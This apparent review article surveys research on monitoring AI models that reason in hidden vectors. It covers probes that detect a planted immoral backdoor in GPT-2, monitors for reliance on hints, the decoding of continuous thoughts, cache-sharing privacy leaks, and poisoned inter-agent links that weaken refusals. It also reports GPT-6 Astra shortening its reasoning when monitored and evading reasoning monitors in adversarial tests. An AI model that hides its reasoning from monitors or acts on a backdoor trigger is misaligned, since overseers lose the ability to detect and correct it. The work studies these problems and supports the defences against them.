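In one scenario, Laurence plans to take his dogs to the park but then remembers that he promised to attend his children's dance recital. In the model's output, he goes to the recital in the first three conditions and to the park in the fourth.

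Ramjee calls the model's internal state "armed" if adding the release trigger would make the model act immorally. With this definition, researchers can label a state without interpreting the vectors. The definition also covers cases that an output monitor would miss because the visible action is harmless.

Ramjee trained a separate linear probe for each of the model's six continuous thoughts. The training examples came from runs with both triggers and runs with only the release trigger, and these two groups ended in different actions. The main test was whether the probes could also distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with no trigger, because the actions in both of these groups were almost always moral.

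| Continuous thought | AUROC, conditions used in training | AUROC, arming trigger against none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.978 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.724 |
| 6 | 0.943 | 0.651 |

Ramjee proposes that the model plans something immoral in its early thoughts and suppresses it later as it settles on a moral action. Consistent with this, the average cosine similarity between thoughts with the arming trigger and thoughts without triggers rose from 0.9952 at the first thought to 0.9991 at the sixth. A monitor should therefore check the first thought separately. A probe on the average of all six had an AUROC of only 0.761.

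### What the probe may have detected

A simpler explanation for the probe's success is that it may be detecting traces of the arming trigger, a token that appears in only one half of the training comparison and only one half of the test. Those traces might fade over six steps whether or not the model was planning anything. To rule out this explanation, Ramjee could train the model with another trigger that has no effect on its behaviour and check whether the probe ignores it.

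The test labels also don't quite match the definition. With both triggers, the model still acted morally in 12.4% of scenarios, so the arming trigger had apparently not armed it there, but those scenarios are still labeled as armed in the probe's test.

At the first thought, the probe caught 88.7% of armed cases and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the others. If one conversation in 1,000 were armed, fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. The results for the sixth thought are less certain, because the paper reports accuracy on the same test as 58.3% in one table and 74.0% in another.

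Ramjee deliberately planted the behaviour in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. A large model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might represent its plans differently. It would also have no known release trigger, so developers would need another way to bring out the behaviour before they could label any examples.

### Comparing written and continuous reasoning

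Ramjee had no model that reasoned in writing to compare against. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares four versions of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. One version answers directly, and another reasons in writing. The third, CODI, uses six continuous thoughts and learns partly by imitating a version of itself that writes out its reasoning. The fourth, SIM-CoT, works the same way but trains alongside a decoder that tries to turn each thought into the matching written step.

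The monitor had to detect when the model relied on a hint, which was a supposed answer included in the user's message. The model relied on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. As in Ramjee's study, the label came from comparing two runs. The monitor was given only the run with the hint. All the test hints were correct, because with wrong hints a monitor could do well just by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

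The original CODI model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt included the right answer as a hint. The team therefore trained all four versions to use hints, and saved copies that relied on them to different degrees.

The table gives average AUROC for two monitors. One is a language model trained to classify the question and the monitored model's output together, along with a rough translation of the continuous thoughts for CODI and SIM-CoT. The other is a probe on the monitored model's activations at the answer. The first number in each pair is for the kind of questions used in training and was calculated from the changes reported in the paper. The second is for a new dataset.

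| Model | Maths, text | Maths, probe | General questions, text | General questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

Continuous reasoning was almost as easy to monitor as written reasoning on familiar maths problems. On general questions, written reasoning gave the text monitor no advantage. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to activations matter more than whether the model reasons in words. But the monitors for continuous reasoning lost more accuracy on new questions, and the SIM-CoT probe's accuracy fell almost to chance on one dataset.

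Written reasoning helped the monitor on maths questions because the model often contradicted itself. When the model relied on the hint, its answer differed from its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Mismatches were less common on general questions because a model can make up a plausible argument for almost any option. There, the chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of others. Forcing a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions raised the text monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

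These scores may be weak evidence of how well monitors would detect hidden plans. The final versions of all four models gave the correct, hinted answer more than 93% of the time. Whether a case counted as hint reliance therefore depended mostly on whether the model would have got the question wrong without the hint, and a monitor could predict that by learning which questions are hard. The text monitor for the model without reasoning received only the question, the hint and the answer, yet it scored 0.87 on maths. The models also had no incentive to hide their use of hints.

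### Turning vectors back into words

The rough translation in these tests came from vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. This method applies the scoring step that a continuous-thought model skips, so it lists the tokens the model would have been most likely to write. For CODI's maths problems, the most common results were arithmetic symbols and digits. For general questions, they were words such as "typically", "especially" and "generally", which give no information about the argument. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) also notes that projection recovers only fragments.

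A trained decoder produces whole steps instead of single tokens, but those steps may be wrong. In one of Ferreira and colleagues' examples, James delivers 600 newspapers, with 198 going to District A and 209 to District C, which leaves 193 for District B. The hint also gave 193 as the answer. SIM-CoT answered 193, but its decoded thoughts included "198+100=278". The decoded text doesn't show whether the thoughts contained nothing useful and the model copied the hint, or the decoder mistranslated a correct calculation. On general questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, starting with "People", for every thought.

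Other methods use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Some insert the activation into the describing model's prompt, and others train a model specifically to describe activations. The describing model could answer direct questions, such as whether a vector is related to deception. But language models can write a plausible description of almost anything, so a fluent answer is not evidence that it is correct.

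### How to test a translation

One argument for trusting translations is that continuous thoughts are similar in structure to the activations of a model that writes out the same reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports this similarity and calls continuous thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning steps. The similarity is evidence that the vectors contain information about those steps, but the model may not use that information to reach its answer.

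*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, that changing an intermediate state should change the answer to match. Suppose a model has to calculate how many pens are left after someone buys three boxes of four and gives away five. The intermediate result is 12 and the answer is 7. With six pens per box, they would be 18 and 13, so changing the intermediate state from 12 to 18 should change the answer to 13.

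A good decoder should produce 12 for the first question and 18 for the second, but a decoder could also get these numbers by picking up traces of the question in the vector and doing the multiplication itself. A better test is to insert the vector that supposedly contains 18 while the model is working on the first question. If the answer changes from 7 to 13, the model was using the number that the decoder found. If the answer stays at 7, the decoder may have found something that didn't influence the answer, or the model may have kept a second copy of the result elsewhere.

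*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* tests its own decoder on pairs of questions that differ by one edit, which changes an intermediate value. The decoder usually recovered the new value, and the model's answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in earlier models. But the decoded text contained every intermediate result in the right order for only about half of the questions.

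These tests work because arithmetic has known intermediate results to check a translation against. Nobody has a correct transcript of a plan to deceive. A model like Ramjee's could provide a partial check, since a good translator should describe immoral reasoning when the model is armed and moral reasoning when it isn't.

### Agents that exchange vectors

AI agents working together on a task usually send each other written messages, which a monitor can check and investigators can read later. In latent communication, agents send vectors instead. The receiver doesn't have to wait for the sender to write a message, but there is no written record.

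Liu's survey compares 18 methods, most of which send one of three things. Input embeddings carry the least information, because they don't include the results of the sender's reasoning. The vectors that pass between layers include some of those results. The key-value cache, a transformer's working memory of everything it has read, carries the most.

For every token, each layer of the model computes a key vector and a value vector, which are stored in a cache. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with all the stored keys and gives more weight to the values whose keys match best. An agent that receives another agent's cache can continue as if it had read the same material. That material may include a medical record that the first agent consulted but would never have quoted in a message.

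### How LCGuard limits leaks

*LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a cache as unsafe if an attacker's decoder can reconstruct the sender's private input from it. As with Ramjee's armed states, nobody has to interpret the vectors, but the developers need to specify which inputs are private.

LCGuard trains two networks against each other. An attacker tries to reconstruct the private input from the shared cache, and a second network alters the cache before the agent sends it. The second network tries to reduce

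task loss − β × reconstruction loss

The first term is low when the receiving agent can still do its job, and the second is high when the attacker fails. The constant β sets how much the system gives up in performance to protect privacy. (The paper's printed formula has a plus sign, which would reward leaks and contradicts its own description of the training.)

The table shows results for four agents in a chain, all running a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. Attack success is how often the attacker recovered private information.

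| Protection | Attack success | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| PrivAct, which restricts outputs | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| ADAPT, which adds random noise | 0.332 | 0.420 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, one link at a time | 0.259 | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, whole system | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

PrivAct did little to stop the attacker because it controls what agents reveal in their outputs, and the private information was in the cache. LCGuard worked best when it was trained against an attacker with access to every link at once, since an attacker can combine small leaks from several agents.

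The attacker still succeeded about a fifth of the time, and a stronger decoder than the ones used in training might recover more. Some of the paper's other results probably contain a copying error. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each of the five methods has the same attack success and helpfulness scores on two different benchmarks. LCGuard also doesn't make the messages readable, so it protects secrets but doesn't help a monitor detect a harmful plan.

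### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Agents built on different models need a small network, called a link, to translate one model's vectors into a form the other can use. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained such links on 1,904 harmless maths examples and left the agents unchanged. They then sent the systems harmful requests from four standard tests and measured harmful compliance, an average score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the system fulfils more of the requests.

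| System | Harmful compliance, text → vectors | Seconds per query, text → vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 → 31.1 | 2.65 → 1.96 |
| Three agents in a chain | 3.2 → 31.7 | 2.30 → 1.84 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 → 20.8 | 8.44 → 3.34 |

In the two-agent system, the probability that the answer began with a refusal fell from 0.84 with text to 0.29 with vectors. Forcing the first word to be "No" cut harmful compliance from 31.1 to 3.7, so the final agent could still refuse once it had started to. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that maths training rewarded the links for getting the final agent to answer and did not reward refusals.

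The extra training, rather than the use of vectors, may explain some or all of the increase. Other researchers have found that training a single model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and the text systems in this comparison had no extra training. Testing a text system trained on the same maths examples would show how much of the increase comes from the training alone.

An attacker who can alter the links can do much more damage. Mixing 212 harmful examples into the training data raised average compliance across the three systems from 27.9 to 58.2. A stronger attack, which rewarded the links directly for harmful answers, raised it to 76.9. In the system with a summariser, compliance reached 95.9 while accuracy improved on both the maths and the science test, so a developer who checked only performance would have missed the attack.

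Retraining the links to refuse harmful requests reduced harmful compliance, averaged over all the attacks and systems, from 70.3 to 4.8, which is lower than before the attacks. The training partly rewarded responses for starting with a common refusal phrase, and the harmless test questions were all about maths or science, so these systems might refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The final answers in these systems are still text, so an output monitor can catch harmful ones. But investigators can't use it to identify which agent caused a harmful answer, because the messages between agents are vectors.

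### Do deployed models reason this way?

No leading deployed model is known to have replaced its written reasoning with continuous thoughts. The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth, which means running text through the same layers more than once. This lets a model do more computation before writing each word, but it still has to write words to reason at length.

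After the report appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post collecting OpenAI's statements, also quotes staff who deny that the model reasons in vectors. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

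Astra's written reasoning has nevertheless become less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model followed instructions to control its written reasoning 60.9% of the time when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes writes less reasoning when it has information that a monitor is checking it, especially when it is doing something it shouldn't. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model could evade monitors of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to evade them. The company found no sign of complex reasoning hidden in Astra's ordinary text, and monitors that also check the model's actions still work much better.

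Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than changes in the architecture. A more capable model can do more within its layers without writing anything down. Outsiders can't check this explanation without knowing how much of the decline comes from recurrent depth.

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish independently verified figures for opaque serial depth. This measure, introduced by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates how many reasoning steps a model can do in sequence without writing any of them down. A model that feeds vectors back to itself for hundreds of steps would have a much higher figure than one that writes a word after every pass through its layers.

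The measure can miss latent communication, because sharing a key-value cache may add very little depth. So Redwood also wants companies to disclose whether their agents exchange vectors, receive parts of each other's caches or store shared memories as vectors. The proposal covers both internal and released models, so that outsiders would learn about a change before a company had built products around it.
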